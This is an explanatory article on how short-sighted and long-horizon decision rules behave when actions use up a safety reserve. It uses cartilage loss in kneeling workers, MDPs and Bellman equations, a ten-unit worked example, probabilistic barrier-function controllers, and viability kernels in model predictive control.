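# Short-sighted and long-horizon optimisation when actions use up a safety reserve

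## What is a safety reserve, and what makes a decision rule short-sighted?

A safety reserve is a quantity that causes a system to fail if it runs out. Examples are the fuel in an aircraft, a bank's capital and the stock of fish in a fishery. When profitable actions each use up a little of the reserve, losses that may be harmless individually can add up to failure. Several fields study this problem, including decision theory, control theory (the mathematics of steering machines and processes) and reinforcement learning, in which a computer program learns from rewards which actions to take.

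Damage to workers' knees shows this pattern. *The role of cumulative physical work load in symptomatic knee osteoarthritis* (Seidler, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2008) compared 295 men from the Frankfurt area who had knee osteoarthritis, the gradual breakdown of the joint's cartilage, with a random sample of 327 men from the city's population register. It added up each man's lifetime hours of kneeling or squatting at work. After adjustment for age, weight, sport and heavy lifting, the odds of the disease were 2.4 times as high for men with more than 10,800 hours as for men with none. Men with fewer than about 4,800 hours showed no increase. Someone who kneels for two hours a day, 220 days a year, would reach 10,800 hours in about 25 years. The 2.4 figure is a rough estimate because its 95% interval runs from 1.1 to 5.0 and the men reported their hours from memory.

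The results of a much larger Swedish study are consistent with this. Gustafsson, Wahlström and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational biomechanical risk factors for hip and knee arthroplasty incidence*, followed 291,062 male construction workers and counted their knee replacements between 1987 and 2019. Bricklayers were among the three trades with the highest risk, 36 to 39% above that of white-collar workers. But the study graded whole trades by how much kneeling they involve and did not add up each man's hours, so the evidence that total hours of kneeling matter comes mainly from Frankfurt.

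The review *ER-resident proteins are key players in cartilage and bone homeostasis* explains that cartilage repairs itself poorly because it has few cells and no blood vessels. A week of rest may therefore stop further loss without restoring the cartilage already lost. As the disease advances, fragments of damaged tissue set off inflammation, which speeds up the damage.

### Failure, and the point where it becomes certain

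The undamaged cartilage is the safety reserve. Failure is absorbing when the system cannot leave the failed state and receives no further reward there. An aircraft that runs out of fuel over the sea fits this description better than a ruined knee does. The knee fits only roughly because surgeons can replace it, and Gustafsson and colleagues note that the operation relieves pain well.

Failure often becomes certain some time before it happens. The point of no return is the level of the reserve from which no sequence of actions can avoid failure. Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second. It needs 25 metres to stop, so at 24 metres from the wall the car is still undamaged, but braking can no longer prevent the crash.

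Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, use a braking car to formalise the same distinction. They divide a system's states into failed states, safe states and "dead-ends", which lead to failure whatever the agent does. They also assume that failure follows within some fixed number of steps after the system enters a dead-end. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) uses a version of the idea in medicine, where a dead-end is a patient's condition from which a bad outcome is certain under every future treatment. The paper aims to identify such conditions and to estimate the probability that each treatment will lead to one. These probabilities matter because a patient who is not yet in a dead-end may still have no treatment that is certain to keep him out of one.

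What a decision-maker can spend without giving up the chance of survival is the buffer: the part of the reserve above the lowest level from which some course of action still avoids failure. A driver 30 metres from the wall has a reserve of 30 metres but a buffer of only 5. (Control theorists give the name viability kernel to the full set of states from which some policy can keep the system within its limits forever.)

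### The ten-unit example

In a small invented example, a system's reserve starts at 10 units, and at each step the decision-maker chooses between two actions, "draw" and "hold".

| Level of the reserve | Draw | Hold |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 10 | pays 3, reserve falls by 1 | pays 2, reserve stays the same |
| 1 to 3 | pays 3, reserve falls by 1 | pays 2, reserve falls by 1 |
| 0 | system has failed, pays nothing | system has failed, pays nothing |

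No action refills the reserve, and chance plays no part. Once the reserve is at 3 or below, it falls by exactly 1 per step whatever the decision-maker does, so 3 is the point of no return. From there, drawing uses up no more of the reserve than holding does. The step that takes the reserve from 1 to 0 still earns a reward, but later steps earn nothing. The reserve starts at 10, and the lowest level from which failure is still avoidable is 4, so the starting buffer is 6 units.

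### Choosing one step at a time

The standard model of repeated choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, transition probabilities (how likely each action is to lead from one state to another) and rewards. The ten-unit example is an MDP with eleven states (the levels from 0 to 10) and two actions. Its transition probabilities are all 0 or 1.

The process is "Markov" because the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses that this makes the state a sufficient summary of the past. The condition is hard to meet when damage builds up slowly. If a model of the bricklayer recorded only his age and today's wage as the state, it would leave out the cartilage he has already lost, and two men in the same state could have very different futures. The theory below therefore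 applies only if the state includes the safety reserve.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. "Always draw" and "draw at 6 or above, otherwise hold" are both policies. If there are finitely many states and the discount factor is below 1, some policy without randomness is best from every state.

A decision rule's horizon and discount factor determine how much of the future it takes into account. The horizon is the number of future steps whose consequences the rule counts. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. When γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away has about 35% of the weight of the same reward now. Discounting also keeps endless sums finite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

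*Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) points out that discounting by γ is equivalent to a probability of 1 − γ, at every step, that the agent passes permanently into a "death" state with no reward. At γ = 0.9, that is a 10% risk per step. Because this risk is the same whatever the agent does, discounting doesn't cover the danger of exhausting a safety reserve, which depends on the agent's actions. The model therefore has to represent the reserve separately.

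The last term, the continuation value, makes the present choice depend on later rewards. It is the expected total of those rewards from a state, given the policy followed from there.

### The Bellman equation

These pieces come together in an equation that bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) }

In words, the value of state s is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state, under the available action that makes this sum largest.

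V(s) is the total discounted reward that the decision-maker can expect from state s by choosing well from now on. "Max over a" means trying every action a and keeping the best result. The immediate reward is r(s, a), and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Σ adds up the values V(s′) of all possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. Everything after the plus sign is the continuation value, discounted by one step, which assumes good choices later on. For a fixed policy, good or bad, the same equation holds without the "max".

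At level 7 of the ten-unit example the equation becomes

V(7) = max { 3 + γ · V(6), 2 + γ · V(7) }

The left-hand option is to draw, which pays 3 and leads to level 6. The right-hand option is to hold, which pays 2 and leads back to level 7, where the same choice comes round again. The value of level 0 is zero, because failure is absorbing. That zero is the only mark that failure leaves in the equation: running out is bad because of the rewards it cuts off, and for no other reason. (A constrained MDP adds a second running total, a cost that must stay under a budget.)

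A myopic rule uses the same equation without the continuation value. It compares an immediate reward of 3 for drawing on the reserve with 2 for the alternative, whether the reserve is at level 10, 7 or 4, because the level affects only the continuation value. Drawing at level 4 takes the system past the point of no return, but the immediate reward is still 3. The resulting loss appears only in V(3), which the myopic rule leaves out.

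Research on depletion usually uses this definition. *Stochastic Depletion Problems* (2008) splits the value of a policy into immediate reward and later value, and the myopic policy maximises only the immediate reward. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, gives an example with a random outcome. One action adds 1 unit to a reserve for certain. The other adds 24 units with probability 0.65 and otherwise removes 30. The reward is the change in the reserve. The gamble gains 5.1 units on average, so a rule that ignores later value prefers it at every reserve level, even at 20 units, where it has a 35% chance of exhausting the reserve and ending the process.

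### Three kinds of short-sightedness

People call a decision short-sighted for at least three reasons, and the behaviour can look the same in each case. For example, three bricklayers might each take on extra kneeling work for better pay. The first plans his money a month at a time and never considers his knees at sixty. The second does consider them, but gives almost no weight to pain thirty years away. The third cares a great deal about his old age but wrongly believes that cartilage grows back.

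Someone who plans one month at a time has a short horizon, which makes him myopic in the strict sense. His rule gives full weight to the few steps within that horizon and none to the rest, so a loss beyond it cannot change his choice, however large the loss is.

Heavy discounting works differently because the weights shrink but never reach zero. At γ = 0.5, a loss ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of its size, so a loss of 5,000 would still count for about 5, enough to outweigh the one extra unit gained by drawing instead of holding. The two rules are identical only when γ is exactly 0, which removes the continuation value, and this may be why they are easy to confuse.

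In *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Denis (2019) notes that researchers usually use "myopic" only for γ = 0, and he proposes a broader definition. In any finite MDP, there is a threshold γ* above which the same policy remains optimal for every γ below 1. Denis calls every discount factor below that threshold myopic. In his example, an agent can stay where it is and collect a tiny reward ε at every step, or walk H steps without reward to a place that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. Staying is better exactly when ε is greater than γ to the power H. With γ = 0.9, a value he describes as typical, and H = 50, that power is about 0.005. A reward of 0.01 per step is then enough to keep the agent where it is, even though it could reach a place that gives 100 times as much per step. The agent still counts every future reward,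 so "heavily discounting" is a more exact description than "myopic". Denis's threshold also depends on the problem, so a γ that is high enough in one MDP can be far too low in another.

The man who believes that his cartilage grows back has a long horizon and discounts the future only mildly, but his estimate of V(s′) is wrong. Any agent that has to learn the continuation value from experience can make this mistake, and the estimate can be too low or too high. Zhang and colleagues describe a beginner who drives off several narrow roads through lack of skill, concludes that narrow roads are very dangerous, and stops practising on them. He has underrated states that a better driver would find safe. Overrating is the error that empties a reserve, particularly when the agent has seldom been in the late, depleted states whose value it needs to know. A longer horizon or a higher γ corrects neither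 error, because both only give more weight to a wrong estimate. In *Completion vs Optimality*, Maass and Janzen (2026) trained a program on simulated bricklaying careers. The program did not discount the future at all, yet its careers ended at a mean age of 27.8 when they could have lasted until 65.

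## How can a rule that is safe at every step still end in failure?

A decision rule can pass a safety check at every step and still lead to failure in two ways. Each step may use up some of the reserve until no safe action is left, or each step may carry a small chance of failure, and over enough steps these add up to a large one. The ten-unit example shows the first, since it involves no chance.

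### Running out of safe actions

In that example, a decision-maker who follows the myopic rule draws ten times, collects 30 and fails. Someone who drew six times and then held at level 4 would have 26 after ten steps, but would reach 30 at step twelve and keep earning 2 per step forever.

Now add a safety check that forbids any action that would bring the reserve to 0 on the next step.

| Decision | Level before | Level after drawing | What the check permits |
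|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 10 to 5 | 9 to 4 | both actions |
| 7 | 4 | 3 (point of no return) | both actions |
| 8 and 9 | 3 and 2 | 2 and 1 | both actions |
| 10 | 1 | 0 (failure) | neither action |

The check permits nine draws in a row. At the tenth decision, the level is 1, and the check forbids both drawing and holding because either would take the level to 0. The decisive mistake was the draw three decisions earlier, at level 4, when holding would still have kept the system going forever. The check permitted that draw because level 3 is not yet a failure.

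The driver who is 24 metres from the wall and can no longer stop would pass a similar check, because after another second at 20 metres per second he would still be 4 metres away.

The check fails because its limit is too low. If holding preserved the reserve at every level, the same check would work, because it would forbid the tenth draw and the decision-maker would hold at 1 indefinitely. It would also work in the original example if it forbade any action that takes the reserve below 4. A one-step check is enough whenever every state it accepts offers some action leading to another accepted state. The viability kernel is the largest set of states with this property. Finding the limit of 4 in the example, however, requires knowing what happens several steps later.

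### Small chances that add up

Suppose that a system which has survived so far fails on the next step with probability ε (epsilon). It survives one step with probability 1 − ε. To survive two steps it must get through the first and then, having done so, the second, which has probability (1 − ε) × (1 − ε). Carrying on in this way gives (1 − ε)^T for T steps, so

P(failure within T steps) = 1 − (1 − ε)^T

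With a failure chance of ε = 0.001 per step, a system has about a 63% chance of failing within T = 1,000 steps, and half of such systems fail within 693. People often estimate the chance of failure by multiplying ε by T, which is accurate while the result is small. For 100 steps this gives 10%, close to the true 9.5%, but for 1,000 steps it gives 100%, far above 63%.

The formula doesn't need the shocks at different steps to be independent. It needs only that the risk is ε at each step for a system that has got that far. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, use the same argument for machines under automatic control. If a controller keeps the risk at every step to δ or less, they show, the chance of surviving H steps is at least (1 − δ)^H. This is a lower bound, because a controller that usually stays well under its limit does better. A limit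 of 0.001 per step therefore allows a 63% chance of failure over 1,000 steps without making it inevitable. (Guaranteeing a figure below 10% would take a limit of about 0.0001.)

A constant ε is often unrealistic, since a system with little reserve left is usually easier to push into failure. When the risk differs from step to step, the chance of survival is the product (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)…(1 − ε_T). Suppose the risk per step is 0.001 when the reserve is full at level 10 and doubles with each unit lost, and the system loses one unit every 100 steps. After 400 steps the chance of failure is 78%, whereas an estimate based on the risk at full reserve would give only 33%. The risk per step never exceeds 0.008, so a rule that forbids risks above 1% per step would have permitted all 400 steps.

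The risk of failure at each step can also fall over time. If it starts at 0.001 and shrinks by 1% at every step, perhaps because the reserve is growing, the chance of ever failing is only about 9.5%, however long the system runs. Failure is therefore not always certain, even when the risk never ends. Mestres and colleagues write that a system with unbounded disturbances will leave its safe region in finite time with probability 1. That seems too general, because a reserve that grows on average by a fixed amount per step has some chance of never reaching zero, even when shocks can be arbitrarily large.

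Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) prove in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* that, when disturbances and the safe region are bounded, a system has a positive chance of staying safe forever from at least one starting state if and only if the safe region contains a "robust invariant set". This is a set of states that no possible disturbance can push the system out of. Without such a set, the system is certain to fail eventually from every starting state, however small the risk at each step.

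### Why limiting risk over an instant isn't enough

Control engineers face this problem in robots and vehicles that must choose an action many times a second. In *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2021) explain that checking only the next instant is fast but lets risk build up, while checking far ahead takes so much computation that the machine may react too late to stay safe.

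Many fast controllers use a barrier function, φ (phi), which is zero or positive while the system is safe and negative when it is not. Without noise, checking φ at every instant works well, because a system that never crosses the boundary in the next instant never crosses it at all. With normally distributed noise, there is always some chance of a large shock, so the chance of staying safe is slightly below 1 at every instant, and these small risks add up over time.

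Wang and colleagues compare their method with three existing controllers of this kind. The first limits how fast φ may fall on average. The second requires a similar limit to hold with high probability at each moment. The third keeps the average of the worst outcomes for φ at the next time step, called the conditional value at risk, above a minimum.

A limit on the average change in φ is particularly weak. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020), by Andrew Clark, contained a theorem that such a limit keeps a system safe with probability 1. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (2023), by So, Clark and Fan, refutes the theorem. It gives the example of a particle that moves at random, with no tendency to go up or down, and is safe while its position is zero or above. If φ is the position, its average change is zero, which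 satisfies the limit at every moment. Yet if the particle starts at 1 and the variance of its position grows by 1 per unit of time, it leaves the safe region by time 1 in 32% of runs, and by time 100 in 92%.

So and colleagues also derive a stricter instant-by-instant condition that does guarantee safety. It requires the push away from the boundary to grow without limit, and fast enough, as the system gets closer. With constant noise, a push proportional to 1 divided by the distance prevents crossing if the constant of proportionality is large enough, but a push proportional to 1 divided by the square root of the distance grows too slowly and leaves some chance of crossing. Real brakes and motors have a maximum force, so they can't meet such a condition all the way to the boundary.

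### Controlling the long-term probability itself

Wang and colleagues' solution is to apply the instant-by-instant check to a different quantity. In place of φ they use F, the probability that the system will stay in the safe region for the next H units of time, starting from its current state. The controller may choose only actions that satisfy

D_F ≥ −α · (F − (1 − ε))

Here ε is the tolerated chance of failure over the whole window of length H, so the target for F is 1 − ε. D_F is the current expected rate of change of F under the action being considered. In the simplest version, α is a positive constant that sets how quickly F may approach the target.

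With ε = 0.1 and α = 1, the target is 0.9. If F is 0.95, the controller may choose an action that lowers it by at most 0.05 per unit of time on average. If F is 0.9, the action must not lower it on average. If F is 0.85, the action must raise it by at least 0.05 per unit of time on average.

The controller checks this condition one step at a time. At each step, it finds F at the current state and how F varies between neighbouring states, then calculates D_F for the possible actions. It takes the permitted action closest to the one it would otherwise have chosen. It can find this action quickly for a large class of systems, because in those systems D_F depends linearly on the action.

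The paper's main theorem states that if F starts above the target and the condition holds at all times, the average of F over all possible runs never drops below the target. This is because the average can fall only while it is above 0.9, and the permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero as the average approaches 0.9.

This guarantee applies to an average, which is still 0.9 if 90 runs out of 100 are certain to stay safe and ten are certain to fail. The theorem's condition also can't hold "at all times" when failure is absorbing, because it requires F to rise after a failure, when F is 0 and no action can raise it. The controller can still apply the condition in every run that has survived so far, but small chances of failure then accumulate over periods longer than H. If a surviving system always has a 90% chance of getting through the next H units of time, only about 35% of systems get through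 ten such periods.

### The simulations

The 2021 paper tests the method on a system whose state is a single number, which starts at 3 and is safe at 1 or above. Random noise affects the state, and an ordinary controller pushes it down towards the unsafe region. The tolerated chance of failure is 0.1 over a window of 10 units of time, and the controller acts every 0.1 units. In the harder of two tests, each method took the riskiest action that its own condition allowed. The new method kept the average of F close to 0.9 throughout, while the three existing methods failed to keep it high. Among these, the limit on the average did worst and the limit on the worst outcomes did best. Wang and colleagues think the methods failed mainly because rare events accumulated.

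In the other test, each method overrode the ordinary controller only when that controller was about to break the safety condition. The new method again had the highest share of safe runs.

*Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2024) repeats these tests and adds a trap. Once the state falls to 1.5, control has no effect and the state drifts down at 3 per unit of time. A state of 1.5 is still safe, because the boundary is at 1, but it is close to a point of no return, since only a lucky shock can push the state back out of the trap. With the riskiest permitted actions, the average of F stayed at about 0.8 under the new method and was 0 under all three existing methods.

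The figure of 0.8 is below the target of 0.9, probably because no action inside the trap can satisfy the condition, so the theorem's assumption fails there. The comparison also puts the older methods at a disadvantage, because their barrier function measured the distance to 1. An engineer who knew about the trap could have measured the distance to 1.5 instead, just as a limit of 4 repairs the one-step check in the ten-unit example. The tests also used small invented systems, with 50 or 100 runs per test and one choice of settings for each rival method, so the numbers illustrate the mechanism better than they predict performance in a real machine.

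### Where the looking ahead takes place

The "myopically verifiable" method uses a short-sighted check, but that check can't ensure long-term safety by itself because it relies on F. F describes the next 10 units of time, or 100 control steps, and has to be calculated. The 2024 paper's algorithm does this before the controller takes its first action.

The paper offers two ways to calculate the chance of staying safe over a time window. One is to simulate many complete futures under a given controller and count how many stay safe. The experiments used 10,000 simulated runs for each estimate, or up to a million simulated steps. The other is dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the window to find the best action in each state at each step. This is the Bellman equation again, with survival as the only reward. Either way, the method still looks ahead, but it does most of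 the computation in advance.

The policy that F assumes also matters, as the ten-unit example shows. If F is the chance of survival under the best available policy over a window of at least three steps, it equals 1 at levels 4 to 10 and 0 below that. The condition then forbids drawing at level 4, which is the right place to stop. If F instead assumes that the decision-maker will always draw, and the window is five steps, F is 1 only at level 6 and above. The decision-maker then stops at 6 and leaves two usable units of the buffer unspent. With a window of ten steps, F is 0 even at the start, so the theorem doesn't apply.

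Calculating F can take a lot of computation, which *Fractional Risk Analysis of Stochastic Systems with Jumps and Memory* (2026) notes grows with the length of the horizon and the number of starting states. Rare failures make F even harder to estimate. When the true value of F is 0.9, 10,000 simulated runs give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.003. When the tolerated chance of failure is 1 in 10,000, the same number of runs at that limit will contain one failure on average, which is too few to tell an acceptable risk from one twice as large. If the model behind the simulations is wrong, F will be wrong too, and the controller may use up a reserve that the model wrongly treats as renewable.

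The method does save planning time during operation. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) combined it with receding-horizon planning, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, takes the first step and then plans again. The paper reports 30 simulations of a car keeping to its lane on an icy road with unknown friction, with a target probability of 0.9 for staying safe. Two existing planners failed to keep the car in its lane when they planned 10 steps ahead, but succeeded at 20. The planner with the added condition on long-term probability met the target at both lengths. In further tests on icy, wet and dry roads, it was much safer than the other two at similar speeds. The long-term probability depended on the current estimate of the road's friction as well as the car's state, so the method had to compute more cases.

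## How far ahead must a planner look?

A planner must look far enough ahead for its plan to include the loss that follows from crossing the point of no return. In the ten-unit example, a planner that adds up rewards needs to look five steps ahead, while a check that considers only survival needs four.

### Counting the steps at level 4

Suppose the reserve is at 4, the lowest level from which failure is still avoidable. A planner maximises its total reward over a fixed number of steps, without discounting. The table gives the highest total it can reach after each possible first action.

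| Steps planned | Best total if it draws first | Best total if it holds first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | draw |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | draw |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | draw |
| 4 | 12 | 11 | draw |
| 5 | 12 | 14 | hold |
| 6 | 12 | 16 | hold |

For plans of up to four steps, drawing at every step yields the highest total. The fourth draw takes the reserve from 1 to 0 but still yields 3, and the plan ends before the failure reduces the total. With five steps, a planner that draws first still collects only 12, because the system has failed by the fifth step. Holding once and then drawing four times yields 14, so the planner holds first.

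A pure safety check rules out an action if every continuation brings the reserve to 0 within the steps checked. After a draw at level 4, the reserve passes through 3, 2, 1 and 0. The check needs four steps to rule out this draw, because a three-step check reaches only 1 and permits it. The reward planner needs one more step because failure does not reduce its total reward until the first missing reward.

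### The delay before failure

The same reasoning applies to other systems. Let k be the largest number of steps a system can take from crossing the point of no return to failing, counting both the crossing and the failure. A safety check must look k steps ahead, and a planner that detects failure only through lost rewards must look at least k + 1 steps ahead. In the example, k is 4. The necessary horizon depends on this delay, so a system meant to run for a million steps may need a horizon of only five.

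*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) illustrates this with a car, for which the necessary horizon is at most the time it takes to stop. The braking car described earlier takes 2.5 seconds to stop from 20 metres per second and 5 seconds from twice that speed. A bricklayer might need a horizon of many years if his knees fail long after rest could have saved them.

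Their theory assumes, as Zhang and colleagues do, that the delay before failure has an upper limit. If a doomed system could survive for an arbitrarily long time, no fixed horizon would always be long enough.

Thomas and colleagues also calculate how heavily a learning program must penalise failure. Discounting shrinks a late penalty, so a longer delay calls for a larger one. Suppose every ordinary reward lies between r_min and r_max, and a failed system pays a penalty C at every step forever. The program will always prefer a safe action to one that crosses the point of no return if

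C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^k − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, C must exceed about 1.9 when k is 10, and about 193 when k is 50. In the ten-unit example the threshold is negative, so earning nothing after failure is deterrent enough. (The paper's exponent is H*, the delay counted from the state after the crossing. Its proof seems to miss the crossing step, so the formula above uses k = H* + 1.)

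Engineers often don't know the delay and have to guess a horizon. In tests on simulated robots that had to move without falling or flipping over, Thomas and colleagues tried plans of 5 and 10 steps and found that 10 worked slightly better. They avoided a very long horizon because prediction errors build up along the plan.

### Why a plan uses up the reserve before it ends

The five-step planner holds at level 4, but its full plan is to hold once and then draw four times, which leaves the reserve at 0. A twenty-step plan made at level 4 also ends at 0, after sixteen holds and four draws. Looking further ahead only postpones the depletion, because the planner assigns no value to any reserve left at the end of the plan.

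Replanning prevents the depletion. In receding-horizon planning, the planner carries out the first hold and then, still at level 4, makes a new five-step plan. That plan also starts with a hold, so the planner never reaches the draws. A planner that carries out the whole plan collects 14 and fails at the fifth step. One that replans at every step has collected 10 by then, but it passes 14 at the eighth step and keeps earning.

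Replanning every second step would be too late here, because the planner would hold, then draw, and reach level 3 before replanning. A planner that carries out c steps of each plan needs a horizon of at least 4 + c steps.

Control theorists have studied this pattern in many other problems. *Dissipativity and optimal control* (2021) describes the "turnpike property", in which long optimal plans stay near one steady state for most of their duration, then often move away from it in a "leaving arc" at the end. In one example, the state is a sum of money, and the optimal plan always spends all of it by the end.

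*Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (2020) finds leaving arcs in plans for harvesting fish when the conditions at the end of the plan don't match the steady state. For example, an extra fish in the sea has value during most of the plan because it can breed, but it has no value at the end if the plan ignores whatever remains. The planner then has a reason to catch it before the plan ends.

*Optimal Control of Pandemic Dynamics via Model Predictive Control* (2026) reports the same effect in a simulated epidemic, where the planner chooses how far to open the economy. Each plan ends with a "greedy exit" that opens the economy too early, because the plan leaves out all costs after its last day. But plans of different lengths begin the same way, so a planner that keeps replanning never reaches the exit. In this model, avoiding the exit required plans of at least 35 days.

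### Making the end of the plan count

A planner can also correct the plan itself with a terminal constraint, which limits the states the plan may end in, or a terminal value, which adds an estimate of later rewards to the plan's total.

Hydroelectric planners use both. The model in *Optimal Generation and Transmission Expansion Planning Addressing Short-Term Constraints* (2019) requires every reservoir to finish at the level where it started. Without this constraint, the model would empty the reservoirs by the end of the plan to avoid paying for thermal power. The rule makes sense for reservoirs because new water flows in. In the ten-unit example nothing refills the reserve, so the same rule would waste it by forbidding every draw. A better constraint there would require the plan to end at level 4 or above.

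*DRL-Based Medium-Term Planning of Renewable-Integrated Self-Scheduling Cascaded Hydropower* (2025) describes guiding a daily schedule with either a target for the water left at the end of the day or a "water value", the estimated future revenue from one more unit of stored water.

Assigning the same value to every unit of reserve would work badly in the ten-unit example. Drawing instead of holding gains 1 and, at level 4 or above, uses one unit of reserve. If each unit is valued below 1, a five-step plan made at level 4 still ends at 0, and if each is valued above 1, the planner never draws, even at level 10.

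The true value of a unit of reserve depends on the reserve level. With γ = 0.9, the continuation values are about 8.1 at level 3, 20 at level 4 and 21 at level 5, so the fourth unit is worth almost 12 and the fifth only about 1. A terminal value has to include the jump between levels 3 and 4.

### The viability kernel

The limit of 4 comes from the viability kernel. *VBOC* (2023), which approximates the kernel for a robot arm, writes the definition as

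V = { x₀ in X : there are actions u₀, u₁, u₂, … such that every later state xᵢ is in X }

X is the set of states within the limits (levels 1 to 10 in the ten-unit example). A state belongs to the kernel if at least one suitable sequence of actions exists, even if most actions from that state lead to failure.

*Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) gives a method for computing the kernel. The method starts with every state-action pair that doesn't cause immediate failure, then repeatedly removes every pair that leads to a state with no remaining actions, until the set of states stops changing.

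| Round | Actions removed | Levels remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Start | both actions at level 1 | 2 to 10 |
| 1 | both actions at level 2 | 3 to 10 |
| 2 | both actions at level 3 | 4 to 10 |
| 3 | drawing at level 4 | 4 to 10 (no change) |

The kernel is levels 4 to 10. The method also finds which actions are safe. Both actions are safe at levels 5 to 10, and only holding is safe at level 4.

Each round amounts to looking one step further ahead. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011), which applies viability theory to ecosystem management, calls the intermediate sets "viability kernels until time k". They contain the states from which the system can last k steps, and they shrink towards the true kernel as k grows. Stopping too early leaves some doomed states in the set. In the ten-unit example, the set stops shrinking at k = 3. Adding the draw that leads to level 3 gives the four steps the safety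 check needed.

Once the exact kernel is known, a one-step check is enough for safety, as explained in the previous section. One step is also enough for a reward planner that has the exact continuation values, because they already include later rewards. With γ = 0.9, drawing at level 4 is worth 3 + 0.9 × 8.1, or about 10.3, while holding is worth 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20. At level 5, drawing is worth 21 and holding 20.9. The planner therefore draws down to level 4 and then holds.

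### Recursive feasibility

Engineers usually call receding-horizon planning "model predictive control". Such a controller can have a plan that respects all the limits at one step and no such plan at the next. Suppose the reserve has to stay above 0 throughout a three-step plan. At level 4, the planner may draw three times, because that ends at level 1. But after the first draw, every three-step plan from level 3 reaches 0, so no acceptable plan exists.

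Recursive feasibility ensures that a planner that starts with an acceptable plan never runs out of them. A planning method has this property if the existence of an acceptable plan now guarantees that another will exist at the next step, and so on indefinitely.

A terminal constraint that requires each plan to end inside the viability kernel can provide this guarantee. After the controller carries out the first action of a plan, the remaining actions still lead to the same final state. Some action from that state stays inside the kernel, so adding it to the end gives a new acceptable plan. In the ten-unit example, a planner at level 6 might plan to draw, draw and hold. After the first draw, it can add another hold to the remaining draw and hold.

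*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) turns this argument into an algorithm. If the computer can't find a new plan in time, the controller continues with the old one and then switches to a simple backup controller. The plan must therefore end in a region where the backup controller can keep the system. This region can be smaller than the full kernel, although a smaller region restricts the planner more. The controller learns its model of the system from data, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

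The algorithm was tested on a simulated upright pendulum with a weak motor. It had to learn how the pendulum behaved while always keeping a way back to the safe region. With one-step plans it could go only one step outside the region, and it soon stopped learning much. Four-step plans worked best. At five steps, uncertainty in the predictions made the algorithm too cautious. The safety guarantee holds at all these horizons, so their length mainly affected how freely the algorithm could explore.

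### The Hamilton–Jacobi safety value

The viability kernel only separates safe states from doomed ones. The Hamilton–Jacobi safety value also measures how much room the system has. Let l(x) be the safety margin in state x, such as the distance to an obstacle. The safety value is

V_s(x) = max over all courses of action of { the smallest l reached at any future time }

It is the best worst margin that the system can achieve from x. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, contrast this with the usual sum of discounted rewards. Good moments can't make up for a bad one, because only the worst moment counts. For a system that moves in steps without chance, the corresponding Bellman equation is

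V_s(x) = min { l(x), max over a of V_s(next state) }

If the margin in the ten-unit example is the reserve itself, the safety value equals the current level at levels 4 to 10, because the decision-maker can hold forever. At levels 1 to 3 it is 0, because the reserve will reach 0 whatever happens. The safety value is therefore above 0 exactly on the viability kernel. At level 3 the discounted reward is still about 8.1, but the safety value is already 0, which means that failure is certain.

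At level 4, both the correct safety value of 4 and an incorrect value of 0 satisfy the equation. One way to find the correct value is to start from the margins and apply the equation repeatedly, which lowers the values at the doomed levels and leaves the others unchanged. Sharpless and colleagues describe another method for a related equation, which is to add discounting and let γ approach 1.

### The cost of calculating the kernel

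Kernels and safety values, like the survival probabilities in the previous section, make decisions quick by doing the lookahead in advance. This advance calculation can be enormous. A grid with 100 values for each variable has 10,000 points for two variables, a trillion for six, and 10²⁸ for the 14 variables that describe a seven-jointed robot arm.

This rapid growth is known as the curse of dimensionality. *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel* (2013) calls exact computation "extremely difficult if not impossible" in general. Its method splits certain large systems into smaller ones and computes a set for each.

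A coarser grid takes less computation but can give a dangerous answer. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) notes that existing grid methods may classify unsafe states as safe. This can happen in the ten-unit example if the grid stores only even levels and rounds odd ones up. A draw at level 4 leads to 3, which the grid records as 4, so drawing appears to leave the reserve unchanged. The same error makes level 2 look safe forever. Rounding down would give the correct limit of 4, but it would treat level 5 as if it were 4.

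*Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) states that the kernel computed on a grid converges to the true kernel as the grid becomes finer and, under certain technical assumptions, stays inside it. The method in the 2025 paper avoids the dangerous error, counting a state outside the kernel as safe, at any grid resolution.

### Two tests of short planning horizons

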